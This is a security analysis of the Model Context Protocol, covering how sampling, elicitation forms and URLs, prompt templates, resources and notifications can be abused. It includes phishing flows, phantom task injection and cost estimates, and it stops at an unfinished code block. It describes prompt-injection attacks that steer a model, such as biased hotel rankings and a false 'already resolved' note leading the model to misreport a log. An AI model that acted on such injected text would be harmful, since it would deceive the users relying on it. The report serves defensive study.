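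The file write is harder to judge because Unit 42 doesn't make clear which call to the model triggered writeFile. The main model may have followed the instruction in the tool result, in which case sampling was unnecessary. Or the copilot may have given the model its own tools during the sampling call. That would be a serious weakness in the copilot, but a sampling request can't require it under the specification.

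There is a simpler problem with the file write as evidence. A malicious server running on the user's machine can write files with its own code, unless a sandbox stops it, so it doesn't need to persuade a model to call its writeFile tool. The attack is more worrying if the tool belongs to another server. A remote flight-search server has no access to the user's disk, but the filesystem server next to it does. Injected text could give the remote server that access, though a tool result could carry the same text just as well.

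The hidden story attack gains the most from sampling, which delivers the model's output directly to the server. A tool result can also waste tokens, by being very long or by telling the main model to write something long, but the user would see much of that output and the attacker would not automatically receive it. The main model would have to pass the text back through another tool call, which the host might display or ask the user to approve.

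| Harm | Does it need sampling? | What sampling changes |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction that persists in the chat | No | Little, since the text still enters through the tool result |
| Misuse of another server's tools | No | More exposure if the host offers its tools during sampling |
| Wasting the user's tokens | No | The extra output stays out of the chat |
| Getting the user's model to work for the attacker | In practice, mostly yes | Answers go straight to the server |
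| Reading context from other servers | No, but other routes need an injection that the main model follows | The server can ask the client to add the context |
| Running an agent on the user's account | In practice, mostly yes | The server controls every step of the loop |

Besides adding to the user's bill, a malicious server could put the user's account at risk, because the model provider sees the server's requests as coming from the user. If the server used sampling to generate banned material, the provider might warn or suspend the user, who may not know that the server ever used the model.

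### What stolen completions cost

A hidden completion costs the number of tokens times the price per token. Unit 42's story of about 1,000 words comes to roughly 1,333 tokens. Prices vary widely between models, so this calculation assumes a round $10 per million output tokens. At $25 per million, every amount would be 2.5 times as large.

1,333 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.013 per call, or about $13 per thousand calls.

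A malicious server with 10,000 users who each call it ten times a day could collect about $1,300 worth of model output daily. Each user would lose about 13 cents a day, which is hard for one person to notice.

A server could request many more completions, such as the 50 per tool call that the main SDKs' default round limit allows. It can also ask for much longer answers. *Secret MCP* (Jo, 2026), a program that turns screenshots of websites into design specifications, sets a limit of between 131,072 and 262,144 tokens for each website. Jo chose this range so that long documents would not be cut off, and cautions that it doesn't represent typical use. An honest server may have a reason to ask for a limit that large, so a client can't treat a large limit alone as proof of abuse.

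| What the server takes in one tool call | Output tokens | Cost per call | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One story of 1,000 words | 1,333 | $0.013 | $13 |
| 50 such stories | 66,667 | $0.67 | $667 |
| One completion at Jo's lower limit | 131,072 | $1.31 | $1,311 |
| One completion at Jo's upper limit | 262,144 | $2.62 | $2,621 |

The last two rows assume that the model fills the whole limit. Many models stop earlier, and a client may support only shorter outputs.

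These figures leave out the cost of the prompt, which matters most in a tool loop because the server resends the whole exchange at every step. If the initial prompt has 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, the tenth request contains 11,000 tokens, but the ten requests together contain 65,000 (10 × 2,000 for the initial prompt, plus 45 × 1,000 for the additions). Some providers reduce this cost by charging less for text they have recently processed.

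Users with a flat subscription may not pay extra, but they lose part of their allowance and may hit a usage limit in the middle of their own work without knowing why.

### What includeContext could expose

The includeContext field lets a server request that the client add information to the prompt. It has three values. The default, "none", adds nothing. With "thisServer", the client adds context from the server that made the request, and with "allServers", it adds context from every connected server.

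Suppose a user has connected the flight-search server and an email server. The flight server sends a sampling request with "allServers" and asks the model to list any personal details in its context. If the client complies, it might put recent emails into the prompt. The flight server doesn't receive that prompt, but it does receive the model's answer, which could contain the same details. This would violate the design principle that a server should not be able to read other servers' data.

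The specification doesn't define what counts as context from a server, so how much the field exposes depends on the host. This context could include tool descriptions, which are fairly harmless, or earlier tool results, which could contain private emails. Even "thisServer" might give the server new information if a host took it to include the user's messages around each tool call. The July 2026 rules address the risk by allowing the client to change or ignore the field. They give the example of a client withholding sensitive information the server would otherwise receive.

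SEP-1577 "soft-deprecated" the wider values, "thisServer" and "allServers", in the November 2025 revision and put them behind a capability that a client has to declare separately. Chafik attributed the change to an ambiguous definition rather than to such leaks. The ambiguity made sampling difficult to implement in full, which Chafik thought may have helped keep the number of clients that supported it low. A later process proposal by the MCP project abolished the term "soft-deprecated" and reclassified both values as deprecated. The project will remove them no later than sampling itself.

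Servers SHOULD NOT use a wider value without the client's declared support, but a malicious server can ignore this rule. A draft rule in SEP-1577 would have required an error in such cases, but Chafik struck it out. The example request on the current sampling page even uses "thisServer". In practice, protection depends on the client's own behaviour. Exposure is probably rare, as the Python documentation notes that "almost no client declares" the capability.

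Setting the field to "none" does not guarantee isolation either. Jo wanted to analyse each website without influence from the others, and used "none" in every request. But the client controls the model and may alter the request, so Jo concluded that "none" is not a security boundary. For stronger separation, Secret MCP can start a new model process in an empty folder for each website.

### How hosts ask for approval

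Microsoft's code editor VS Code added sampling in June 2025. *The Complete MCP Experience* (Kirschner, Peet and Leonhardt, 2025) presented it as a way for servers to use "your existing model subscription" while the user kept control of security, privacy and costs. The editor let users choose which models each server could access.

VS Code now has two sets of controls, depending on which harness runs the session. A harness is the software that manages the agent's work, including its calls to models and tools. According to VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*, the older Local harness prompts the user to authorise a server's access to models. The user can limit the server to certain models and open a log of its sampling requests. A suspicious user could check the log to find a hidden story like the one in Unit 42's experiment.

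The newer Copilot harness accepts sampling only during an active turn, while the agent is working on something the user asked for. It requires approval for each server. In Autopilot, a mode in which the agent works without stopping for the user, the server must already have that approval. The Local harness's model limits and log don't apply to Copilot harness sessions, and Microsoft plans to remove the Local harness in February 2027.

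Approving a server once is weaker than reviewing each request, which the specification recommends. A user who approves a code summariser has agreed to let it use the model, but not to every prompt it will send. If the host asks only once, the user may approve a legitimate request and never see a later one with an added instruction. The approval is also of little help if an attacker later takes over the server.

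Other versions of Copilot may have handled approval differently. Flores's personal blog series, *Copilot CLI Weekly*, described a review prompt for each request when GitHub's command-line Copilot gained sampling in March 2026. VS Code's current documentation describes per-server approval for the harness, which runs on software shared with the command-line version. The approval process may have changed since March, or one of the descriptions may be imprecise.

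Maloyan and Namiot found no visible label on sampling messages in Claude Desktop 1.2.3, Cursor 0.44 or Continue 0.9. This would be worrying in a host that accepts sampling requests, but a host without the feature has nothing to label. Their analysis of the first revision also lists sampling as a capability that the server declares, but it is the client that declares it. This mistake undermines their argument that a server can gain access to sampling by declaring a more modest capability and then exceeding it. Their point about the "user" role doesn't depend on the mistake.

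Two vulnerabilities from 2026 involve related parts of MCP, although neither is a flaw in sampling approval. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), a public vulnerability database entry, describes a data leak between clients in versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 of the TypeScript SDK. If a developer reused one server object and its connection for several clients, one client could receive data meant for another. The advisory, also listed in the GCVE vulnerability database, discusses sampling requests sent while a tool is running. If such a request reached the wrong client, a prompt containing one user's data could go to another user's model. OSV lists the severity as high, at 7.1 out of 10.

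The other flaw, CVE-2026-41613, affected the dialog that VS Code shows before it installs an MCP server. Oasis Security's *Envade* reports that the dialog displayed five settings, but VS Code also installed five that it didn't show, including environment variables and HTTP headers. An attacker could put the harmful part in those hidden settings. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and Oasis Security advises users to update VS Code to version 1.119.1 or later.

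## How can a server's questions be used to deceive the user?

Elicitation lets a server reach the user through a form or a web address that the user's own application presents. A malicious server can use this to collect passwords or send people to fake websites. An honest server can also end up helping an attacker if it doesn't check who is answering its questions. The July 2026 revision kept elicitation but deprecated sampling, which lets a server use the user's model, so elicitation's risks will last longer than sampling's.

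### Forms

Suppose the flight-search server wants to know where the user would like to sit. It sends the client a message and a schema, which lists the fields of the form and the values each one accepts:

```json
{ "method": "elicitation/create",
  "params": {
    "mode": "form",
    "message": "Which seat would you like?",
    "requestedSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "seat": { "type": "string",
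                  "title": "Seat",
                  "enum": ["Window", "Middle", "Aisle"],
                  "default": "Aisle" },
        "insurance": { "type": "boolean",
                       "title": "Add travel insurance",
                       "default": true } },
      "required": ["seat"] } } }
```

The Model Context Protocol requires this schema to be flat, so a form can contain text, numbers, yes-or-no boxes and lists of choices, but no groups of fields inside other fields. This limit is meant to make forms simple for clients to display, but it also helps security a little. A server can't use the schema to supply its own layout, so it can't reproduce a bank's sign-in page inside the dialog. However, the server still writes the message, field titles and descriptions, which can contain any claim.

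Text fields can require an email address, a web address, a date, or a date and time. There is no password format, since legitimate servers have no reason to request a password in a form.

Clients that support default values SHOULD fill them in before the user sees the form. In the example, the insurance box is already ticked, and a user who cares only about the seat may agree to insurance without noticing. The client MUST let users review and change their answers before sending them, but that only helps people who read the whole form.

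If the user doesn't submit the form, the client reports whether they explicitly declined or cancelled by closing the dialog without choosing. The Model Context Protocol guidance suggests that a server offer an alternative after a refusal and ask again later after a cancellation. A malicious server can ask again in either case. The security advice in the protocol's November 2025 revision recommended that clients limit the rate of requests, but the July 2026 version no longer does.

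The user may also never see the form. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation for the Python SDK, a client that is an agent may ask the user or generate an answer automatically. An agent that filled in forms from the conversation could give a server personal details that the user never meant to share.

### Why SEP-1036 added web addresses

Answers to a form pass through the client, which may log them or put them into the model's context. That is acceptable for a seat preference but dangerous for a password. *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* (Barbettini and Dawson, 2025) proposed a second mode that sends the user to a web page instead. Barbettini (2026) gave the reason in a later talk, *URL Elicitation deep dive*: "Some interactions are too sensitive to be chat messages." The proposal became SEP-1036, and URL mode entered the protocol with the November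 2025 revision.

The proposal gives three uses that forms could not serve safely:

- **Passwords and API keys.** These should never travel through intermediary software. Without a safe alternative, developers would request them in forms anyway.
- **Access to the user's accounts elsewhere.** A project-management server may need to read the user's GitHub repositories. Services usually grant such access through OAuth, in which the user signs in at GitHub and approves the request, and GitHub gives the server a token, a string that works as a limited key to the account. MCP already had rules for a client's access to a server, but none for a server's access to a third service.
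- **Payments.** Software that handles card details has to meet the card industry's security standard, PCI, and most MCP clients are not built for that.

Barbettini and Dawson considered letting the client obtain the GitHub token and hand it to the server. They rejected this because MCP's security rules forbid token passthrough, in which a server accepts a token meant for another service and passes it on. They also rejected a feature limited to OAuth, since it would not have covered payments or API keys.

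A payment in URL mode works like this under the July 2026 revision:

1. The client calls a booking tool. The server replies with a message and the address of its payment page.
2. The client shows the user the message and the full address, and asks whether to open it.
3. If the user agrees, the client opens the page in a browser and repeats the tool call with the response "accept".
4. The user pays on the page, which sends the card details directly to the server.
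5. The server checks its own records. If the payment has gone through, it finishes the call. Otherwise it can wait or reply with another request for input.

The "accept" in step 3 means only that the user agreed to open the page. The client gets no direct confirmation of whether the user paid, and it never receives the card number.

### Which rules hold against a malicious server?

The specification sets some rules for servers and others for clients. A malicious server can ignore the rules for servers, because nothing in the protocol forces it to comply. The rules for clients are more useful against such a server, if the host's developer has implemented them.

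| Rule in revision 2026-07-28 | Party | If the server is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| MUST NOT request passwords, keys or payment credentials in a form | Server | The server can ignore it |
| SHOULD NOT put clickable links in a form | Server | The server can ignore it, but the client can show links as plain text |
| MUST NOT put personal data or a ready-made login in a web address | Server | The server can ignore it |
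| MUST tie each request to the user's identity and check who opens the page | Server | The server can ignore it |
| MUST show which server is asking | Client | The client can enforce it |
| MUST offer ways to decline and cancel, and let users edit form answers | Client | The client can enforce it |
| MUST show the full address and make the domain clear | Client | The client can enforce it |
| MUST NOT fetch the page or its metadata in advance | Client | The client can enforce it |
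| MUST NOT open the page without explicit consent | Client | The client can enforce it |
| MUST open the page where neither the client nor the model can read it | Client | The client can enforce it |
| SHOULD highlight the domain and warn about suspicious addresses | Client | The client can enforce it, but may skip it |

Some of the client's duties are stronger now than in June 2025, when the Model Context Protocol rules only recommended that applications identify the server and offer clear ways to decline.

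Showing which server is asking is also not fully reliable, because the protocol doesn't verify server names. A malicious server could name itself after a well-known payment company. A client can reduce this risk by showing the name under which the user installed the server, or the server's actual address.

The ban on fetching a page in advance protects the user's network as well as the user's choice. If a client loaded every address it received, a server could make the client contact machines that only the user's computer can reach. Barbettini and Dawson require clients to guard against this attack, called server-side request forgery.

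Keeping links out of forms means that a legitimate link can appear only in the address field of a URL mode request, where the client shows the domain and asks for consent. A client can therefore refuse to make any other link clickable without breaking servers that follow this rule.

### A form that asks for a secret under an innocent label

The rule against requesting secrets in forms addresses this deception directly, but the server is responsible for following it. To enforce the rule, a client would have to work out what information the server is really requesting.

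Suppose an attacker wrote the flight-search server and wants to take over a user's email account. The server's first form asks for an email address to send the booking details to. The rules allow this because they treat an email address as ordinary contact information. The attacker then asks the email provider to reset the password for that address, and the provider texts a code to the owner's phone. The server's next form asks for the six-digit "booking code" the user just received. If the user copies it into the form, the attacker can set a new password. The server then returns a list of real flights, so the user has no obvious reason to suspect anything.

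The client could follow every rule in the table and still show the user both forms. It would identify the correct server, offer a way to decline, and confirm that the answer had six digits. A filter that looked for words like "password" would find nothing. The text message would probably name the email provider, so a careful user might notice the mismatch. But phones often offer to fill in such codes before the user has read the message.

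*When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a cruder version, in which a restaurant-booking tool shows a pop-up for a "free meal" lottery and asks for the user's government ID number to claim the prize. The current rules don't clearly cover this request. They define sensitive information as secrets and credentials that "grant access or authorize transactions", but in many countries an ID number only identifies a person, so it may not qualify. It isn't ordinary contact or profile information either, and an honest developer could reasonably be unsure whether a form may ask for it. The rules leave such cases to the server's discretion and the user's ability to refuse.

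Someone who can only post a hotel review can't make an honest server show a new form. But if the server copies a hotel's description into a form's message, whoever wrote the description controls part of the text that the user's own application displays.

### A link to an imitation sign-in page

In URL mode, the malicious flight-search server can promise cheaper fares to members of an airline's loyalty programme. It sends the client a URL and a message asking the user to sign in. The client shows both, the user agrees, and the browser opens a page that looks like the airline's but belongs to the attacker. After the user enters a password, the page shows a thank-you message and the server returns some flights with a small discount.

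The client can't see what happens on the page because it has to open it in a way that hides the contents from both the client and the model. On an iPhone, for example, the specification accepts one of Apple's built-in browser components and rules out another that would let the app read the page. This prevents a malicious client from reading the user's password, but it also means that no client can tell from the contents that a page is fake.

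The user's main protection is therefore the address in the consent dialog. The end of the domain shows who controls it, so an address can begin with the airline's name and still belong to someone else. For this reason, clients SHOULD highlight the domain. They SHOULD also warn about Punycode, which encodes domain names containing letters outside the basic Latin alphabet, because some of those letters look almost identical to Latin ones. A password manager may also help, since it normally won't fill in a saved password on an unfamiliar domain.

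These protections fail if the screen shows the wrong address. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) explains how a tool's output can include control codes that make a terminal display one address for a link that leads to another. The article predates elicitation, but a command-line client that printed an elicitation message without removing control codes could have the same weakness.

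Checking the address doesn't always protect the user either. *Weaponize the MCP* discusses consent phishing, in which the attacker registers an app with a real service and sends the victim a link to that service's real approval page. The victim signs in and approves, and the service gives the attacker's app a token for the account. Passkeys normally resist phishing because they work only on the correct domain, but they don't help here because the victim is logging in to the real service.

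The article covers how apps register with services that support MCP, but a malicious server could deliver the same kind of link through URL mode. The user would then have to spot the problem on the approval page, from the app's name or the address that would receive the authorization. In 72 of the 119 remote servers using OAuth that were tested in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the approval step did not properly show that address.

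### An honest server's link, passed to someone else

URL mode can also help an attacker when the server is honest and the link is genuine. In this case, the attacker is another user of the same server. The Model Context Protocol specification describes the attack with a malicious user called Alice and a victim called Bob. Suppose both use a project-management server that can connect to GitHub:

1. Alice asks her assistant to do something that requires GitHub. The server replies with a link for connecting a GitHub account.
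2. Alice doesn't open the link. She sends it to Bob with a plausible excuse, perhaps that everyone on the team has to reconnect their accounts.
3. Bob recognises the service and opens the link. He reaches GitHub's real approval page and approves the connection.
4. GitHub sends the server a token for Bob's account. The server created the link for Alice, so it stores the token under her name.
5. Alice's assistant can now use Bob's GitHub account through the server, within the permissions that Bob approved.

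The rules for clients can't prevent this, because Alice controls her own client and Bob's client plays no part in the attack. Only the server can stop it, by checking that the person who opens the link is the person it created the link for.

The specification gives a way to do this for servers that also have a website. The server sends Alice a link to a page on its own site instead of a direct link to GitHub. When someone opens that page, the server does the following:

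1. It reads the browser's session cookie to find out who has signed in to the site.
2. It looks up which user's client triggered the request.
3. It compares the two accounts, for example by their "sub" value, the identifier that the login system gives each user.
4. It sends the browser on to GitHub only if they match.

When Bob opens Alice's link, his cookie identifies him as Bob, but the request belongs to Alice. The server therefore stops the process before Bob reaches GitHub's approval page. Barbettini and Dawson require servers to verify identity at the beginning and end of the process.

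The server must not rely on the link to identify the expected user. If the link contained Alice's account name and the server trusted it, she could replace it with Bob's before sending the link. The comparison would then succeed, and a badly designed server might still give Alice the token. The specification therefore requires a check that works even if an attacker changes the link.

An example in SEP-1036 sends the user directly to GitHub's approval page, leaving no chance to compare accounts before the user approves. A developer who copied that example and missed the identity rules further down could build a vulnerable server. The final specification's approach has a small drawback for the user, because the consent dialog now shows the server's own domain instead of GitHub's. After the browser opens, the server can redirect it anywhere, and the destination won't be visible to the client.

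The check also requires the server to identify its users, and some servers don't. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found servers, including one for Slack, that log in once at startup with powerful credentials and then use them for every call, no matter who makes it. These servers have no user identity to compare with the browser's.

Checking who opens a link matters for many servers. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 connected to users' accounts at other services. The researchers did not test whether these servers used URL mode or checked who opened their links. They also sampled only servers that let new clients register automatically, so the share may differ among other servers.

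### Phantom task injection

Alice has to persuade Bob to open a link, but Belt's *MCP Phantom Task Injection* describes an attack that needs no contact with the victim, because the honest server delivers the attacker's question. The attack combines three features of the protocol's November 2025 revision: elicitation, sessions and tasks.

A task is a tool call that can keep running after the server's first reply. In that revision, the caller created one by adding a task field to an ordinary tool call. If the server then needed information from the user, it marked the task as waiting for input and could send an elicitation request over the session's open stream. A task could last for hours, and the caller could collect the result when it finished. The specification required the server to check that the caller was entitled to that result.

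On a server that required no login, the session ID was the only thing that linked a request to a client. Belt's attack uses this in four steps:

1. **Obtain the victim's session ID.** Clients sent it in a header with every request, so it could end up in the logs of proxies and monitoring tools. A malicious browser extension or a flaw in a web-based client could also expose it.
2. **Create the phantom task.** The attacker calls one of the server's tools with the stolen ID and asks for a task. The server treats the call as the victim's own.
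3. **Let the server ask.** The tool needs credentials, so the server sends a request for them to the session's stream. The victim's client is listening on that stream and shows the question.
4. **Collect the result.** After the victim answers, the attacker requests the task's result with the same session ID.

The request comes from a server the victim chose to install, over a connection the victim opened. Because the server is real, the request lacks the usual signs of phishing, such as a strange sender or a misspelled domain.

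Belt built a small server whose one tool connects to an outside service and asks for the user's credentials. A second program played the victim and printed its session ID to simulate a leak. The attack took a single web request. About two seconds later, the server sent a credential form to the victim's client, and the attacker then retrieved the captured credentials. The victim program was set to accept every form automatically, so no person was deceived. The demonstration shows that the server would deliver the question to the wrong client, but not how a real user would react.

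What the attacker gains also depends on what the tool returns. Belt's server returned the captured credentials in the task's result. A server that stored a password and returned only a confirmation would not reveal the password this way, but the attacker could still use the stolen session ID to call tools that relied on the new credentials.

Belt reported the attack to Anthropic, which ran a disclosure programme covering MCP at the time. Anthropic praised the demonstration but closed the report as "Informative", a label for findings that don't count as vulnerabilities to fix. It reasoned that the attack needs a server that already breaks the specification's rules on requesting secrets in forms, tying sessions to a user's identity, and controlling access to tasks. Anthropic also passed the finding on to the MCP maintainers and agreed that the specification should state the authentication requirements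 for elicitation and tasks more clearly.

Belt called this position fair and accepted that a fully compliant server would block the attack. But the relevant rules are spread across different parts of the specification, and Belt argued that a developer would not easily see that together they block it. Belt advises developers to require a login on any server that offers tasks or elicitation, and to use session IDs only to route messages.

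The November 2025 text supports Anthropic's reading. It forbids servers from requesting credentials in forms or tying stored elicitation data to session IDs alone. Belt's server broke both rules, so the attack is weak evidence against the protocol's design. Users of a non-compliant server would still be exposed.

The number of such servers is unclear. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote MCP servers on the public internet, of which 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication. Most of the ones they sampled appeared to be tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one was a company's customer database left open to anyone by mistake. They didn't count how many of the 3,233 supported both tasks and elicitation, so the number of vulnerable servers could be far lower.

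Belt presents the attack as an extension of CVE-2025-6515, a vulnerability in an MCP implementation called oatpp-mcp. By Belt's account, that software produced predictable session IDs, so an attacker could guess one and take over the session. Generating random IDs would fix that flaw but would not stop phantom task injection, because an attacker can use a leaked ID even if it is random.

The July 2026 revision removes most of what the attack relied on:

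| Step | Revision 2025-11-25 | Revision 2026-07-28 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain a session ID | The server may issue one, and it can leak | The protocol has no session IDs |
| Create a task in the victim's session | The caller asks for a task | The server decides what becomes a task, and there is no session to place it in |
| Deliver the question to the victim | The server uses the session's open stream | The server puts the question in its reply to the caller |
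| Collect the result | The attacker reuses the session ID | The attacker would need the handle of that particular task |

The change in delivery would stop the attack by itself. When an outsider calls a tool, the server now returns the resulting question in its reply to the outsider, so the victim never sees it.

Tasks remain as an optional extension in which the client asks for updates, according to the Model Context Protocol announcement. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that hosts MCP, notes that the project also removed the command for listing tasks. Without sessions, a server can't easily tell which tasks a caller should be allowed to see. A leaked task handle could still be a risk on a server that doesn't check who is using it, and servers that still accept the November 2025 revision keep the old weaknesses.

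### How often would users fall for it?

There appears to be no published study of how people respond to deceptive elicitation requests, so their success rate with real users has not been measured. Zhao and colleagues built demonstration servers for twelve categories of attack. Elicitation abuse is one of five variants in their category for attacks in a tool's code, so a result for that category would not show how many people would type an ID number into a form.

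The closest evidence concerns dialogs that ask users to approve a tool call. In a user study in *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), nine participants with MCP experience (45%) said they stopped examining warnings and permission requests closely after the first few uses. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tested a new design for approval dialogs with 16 people, but its threat model excluded malicious servers.

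Neither result transfers well to elicitation. Giving away a password means typing it, which takes more effort than the one click that approves a tool call and might make some people stop and think. But a form can seem like a natural part of a task the user started, and people are used to answering questions when they book a flight. An experiment could settle this by giving people an ordinary task in a real host, inserting a deceptive form or link, and counting how many comply. It would also have to compare hosts, since the deception may work better in one that barely shows which server sent the request.

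## How can supplied prompts, resources and notifications steer an agent?

A deceptive form works only if someone fills it in. Prompt templates, resources and server instructions don't require that, because the host puts their text into the model's context and the model may act on it. Most notifications contain little text, but some cause the client to fetch more text. Of these features, the July 2026 revision deprecated only log messages.

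### Who chooses the text, and who writes it

When a user selects a prompt template, the client sends the server the template's name and any details the user filled in. The server returns one or more finished messages. As in a sampling request, the server gives each message the role "user" or "assistant", so text from the server can look like the user's own. A message can also contain images, audio or a whole document from the server.

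The November 2025 rules call prompt templates "user-controlled". The newer Model Context Protocol text clarifies that the user decides when to use a prompt, but the server defines its content. Clients and servers MUST "carefully validate all prompt inputs and outputs" to prevent injection attacks, but the rules don't define a valid output. Defining one would be hard because a template's purpose is to give the model instructions. The rules also don't require the host to show the user the finished text before the model reads it.

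The host application decides how resources reach the model. According to Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026), it can let the user pick from a list, offer a search, or include resources automatically, based on its own rules or the model's choice. With automatic inclusion, the model may read a resource that no person has seen. The page's security rules mostly protect the server's data. Servers must check addresses and file paths, for example, and sensitive resources should have access controls. None of the rules requires anyone to check the text for hidden instructions before it reaches the model.

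Users have even less say over server instructions, because the host decides whether the model sees them. *mcp stateless*, a blog post about the July 2026 release candidate, shows the instructions field in the older handshake, where placeholder text describes it as "Optional usage hints for the client/LLM". A malicious server could use these hints to steer the model towards its own tools and away from another server's. The risk is greater if the host places the hints next to its own standing instructions, where the model may give them more weight than a tool result. The closest category that Zhao and colleagues tested covers a server's name and description, not this field.

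The way a host inserts server-written text also affects whether the model follows instructions in it. Zhao and colleagues found that Claude Desktop passed templates and resources to the model as text files, while fast-agent, an open-source framework for building agents, put them directly into the user's input. Claude Sonnet 4 usually followed the injected instructions in Claude Desktop and rarely did in fast-agent. But direct insertion isn't a reliable defence, because some other models followed a malicious template every time in fast-agent.

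### A template that changes the user's request

Suppose the travel server offers a template called "Compare hotels", and its author takes commission from one hotel in Barcelona:

1. The user picks the template from a menu and enters "Barcelona" and the dates.
2. The client sends the template's name and these details to the server.
3. The server returns a message in the "user" role. It asks for a comparison by price, location and reviews, as the user expects. It also tells the model to rank the author's hotel first and to treat complaints about it as outdated.
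4. The host adds the message to the conversation, and the model writes a neat comparison with that hotel at the top.

The user asked for a fair comparison and has no obvious sign that the model received a different request. Even a user who knows about prompt injection might not suspect a template they chose themselves.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish this kind of change, which alters the criteria or tone of the user's task, from one that adds an unrelated task. Their examples are a code-review template that makes the model approve all code and a template that has the model send what it knows about the user to an outside address. The unrelated task is more dangerous but easier to stop, because the model needs a tool to send the information, the host may ask the user to approve the call, and the model may refuse. A biased comparison needs no tool, and its added criterion looks like a preference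 the user might well have.

Reviewing a template once doesn't guarantee that later prompts will be safe, because the server generates the text again each time someone uses it. The server also receives the user's details before it responds, so it could return a clean prompt for most cities and an altered one for Barcelona, or target only users who enter a particular company's name.

If a non-malicious server's prompt template includes hotel reviews, a stranger's review may arrive in a message with the "user" role, which may make it harder for the model to distinguish the review from the user's request.

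A malicious author can also use a template's field descriptions to request information the task doesn't need. Zhao and colleagues built a server that did this, and Claude Desktop displayed its form. They didn't measure how many people would fill it in. Elicitation has a rule against requesting passwords in forms, but templates have no equivalent rule, so a client that filters elicitation forms should apply the same filter to templates.

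A malicious server can also trick users into picking the wrong template by copying the name of a trusted server's template or giving its own an appealing description. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in which two tools define the same slash command, such as a removal command, and the wrong one runs. A host can avoid this confusion by showing the server's name as part of each command.

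### Resources that change between reads

A resource is an address, and the server can return different content each time the client reads it. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a list of 38 threats to MCP systems, points out that an attacker can use this to adapt the content to the situation.

For example, a user adds the travel server's baggage rules to a long-running conversation, after reading them and finding nothing wrong. The client subscribes to changes in that resource. Later, the following happens:

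1. The server sends a notification with the resource's address.
2. The client reads the resource again.
3. The server returns the same baggage rules with an added instruction for the model.
4. The host updates the text in the model's context.

The Model Context Protocol documentation shows the first three steps, with ordinary content in place of the attack, as the normal way to handle an update. The last step depends on the host, which may instead wait for the user to add the new version. The protocol doesn't require the host to tell the user that the content changed.

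The server can make this switch without a subscription by waiting for the next read. It can also target specific clients. Under the July 2026 revision, clients SHOULD include their name and version in every request, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. A malicious server could therefore return clean text to a known security scanner and altered text to a popular chat program. A scanner could defend against this by identifying itself as an ordinary client.

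The added text can be a false statement rather than a command. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a resource returns a genuine system log followed by a note that someone has already resolved any security problems it shows. If the user asks whether anything is wrong, the model may rely on the note and report that nothing is. A filter that looks for instructions to the model would probably miss the note because it contains none.

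Several details of the feature give the server more influence over what the model reads:

- **Priority and date.** A server can rate a resource's importance from 0 to 1, where 1 means "effectively required", and state when it last changed. Clients can use these values to choose what to include. Zhao and colleagues note that nothing verifies such claims, so a malicious server can give every resource top priority and a recent date.
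- **Several items in one read.** A server may answer a request for one resource with several, such as all the files in a folder. A user who selected one item may therefore add much more text than expected.
- **Web addresses.** If a resource's address begins with https, the client may fetch it directly from the web. Whoever controls that website then controls the content, even if the MCP server is honest. A malicious server could also list an address that only the user's computer can reach. In URL mode elicitation, a ban on fetching pages in advance prevents this, but the rules for resources don't repeat it.

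Shen and colleagues recommend checking resources against a stored fingerprint and raising an alert when content changes unexpectedly. This suits a document that should stay fixed, such as a contract, but doesn't help much with data that is meant to change, such as flight prices.

### Suggestions while the user types

Some templates and resources need a detail such as a city or a web address. The client can request suggestions from the server while the user types. This MCP feature, called completion, is unrelated to the completions a model generates.

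Zhao and colleagues describe a resource that retrieves web pages. When the user types "wiki", the server's first suggestion is Wikipedia's address with a letter missing. A user who accepts it without noticing the error gets a page from the attacker's site.

This example shows how easily a user could choose the wrong address, but the attacker doesn't need the trick here because the malicious server retrieves the page itself. It could return false content even if the user typed Wikipedia's real address. A misleading suggestion is more useful to an attacker when someone or something outside the server's control opens the address. For example, a template might place the chosen address in a prompt, and the model might then open it with another server's browser tool. The user might also copy the address and visit the site later.

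The study describes this attack but doesn't report a separate result for it. It attributes the success of its malicious resource and template code to hosts that let extra code run unnoticed, so those results don't show how often people accept a false suggestion.

The Model Context Protocol rules for suggestions are the same in the November 2025 and July 2026 revisions. Implementations MUST validate inputs, limit the rate of requests and prevent suggestions from revealing sensitive information. These rules help protect an honest server from a client that tries to extract data, for instance by typing each letter of the alphabet to list customers' names. They do little against a malicious server, which can put any address at the top of the list even though servers SHOULD sort suggestions by relevance.

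To get suggestions, the client also sends the server what the user has typed so far. Someone who pastes a password into the wrong field and deletes it a moment later may already have shared it.

### What each notification can do

A notification can't carry a question for the user or a prompt for the model to answer. Its effect depends on what the client does next:

| Notification | Text from the server | What the client does | What can reach the model |
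|---|---|---|---|
| List of tools, prompts or resources changed | None needed | Discards its stored list and fetches a new one | New tool descriptions, and resource descriptions if the host shares them |
| Resource updated | The resource's address | Usually reads the resource again | The new content, if the host includes it |
| Progress | Numbers and an optional message | May show them to the user | Normally nothing |
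| Log message | Severity, a source name and any data the server chooses | May show, filter or store it | Normally nothing |

A change to the list of prompts mainly affects the user, who sees new names and descriptions in a menu. The full text of a prompt arrives only when someone uses it.

Progress and log messages can contain text written by an attacker, but the protocol has no step that passes this text to the model. An attacker can still use these messages to mislead the user, for example by sending a false progress message that asks them to approve the next dialog to avoid losing a booking.

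Whether server logs stay out of the model's context depends on the host. Clients may store log messages, and a coding agent can often read files on the user's computer. Suppose a tool fails and the user asks the agent to find out why. The agent opens the log file, and any instruction the server wrote there enters the model's context. A host can reduce this risk by keeping server logs outside the folders its agent can read, or by marking their content as untrusted when the agent opens them.

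### The July 2026 limits

The July 2026 revision gives clients more control over which notifications they receive. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), a client lists the types it wants when it opens its subscriptions/listen stream. This example again omits the version and other required fields:

```json
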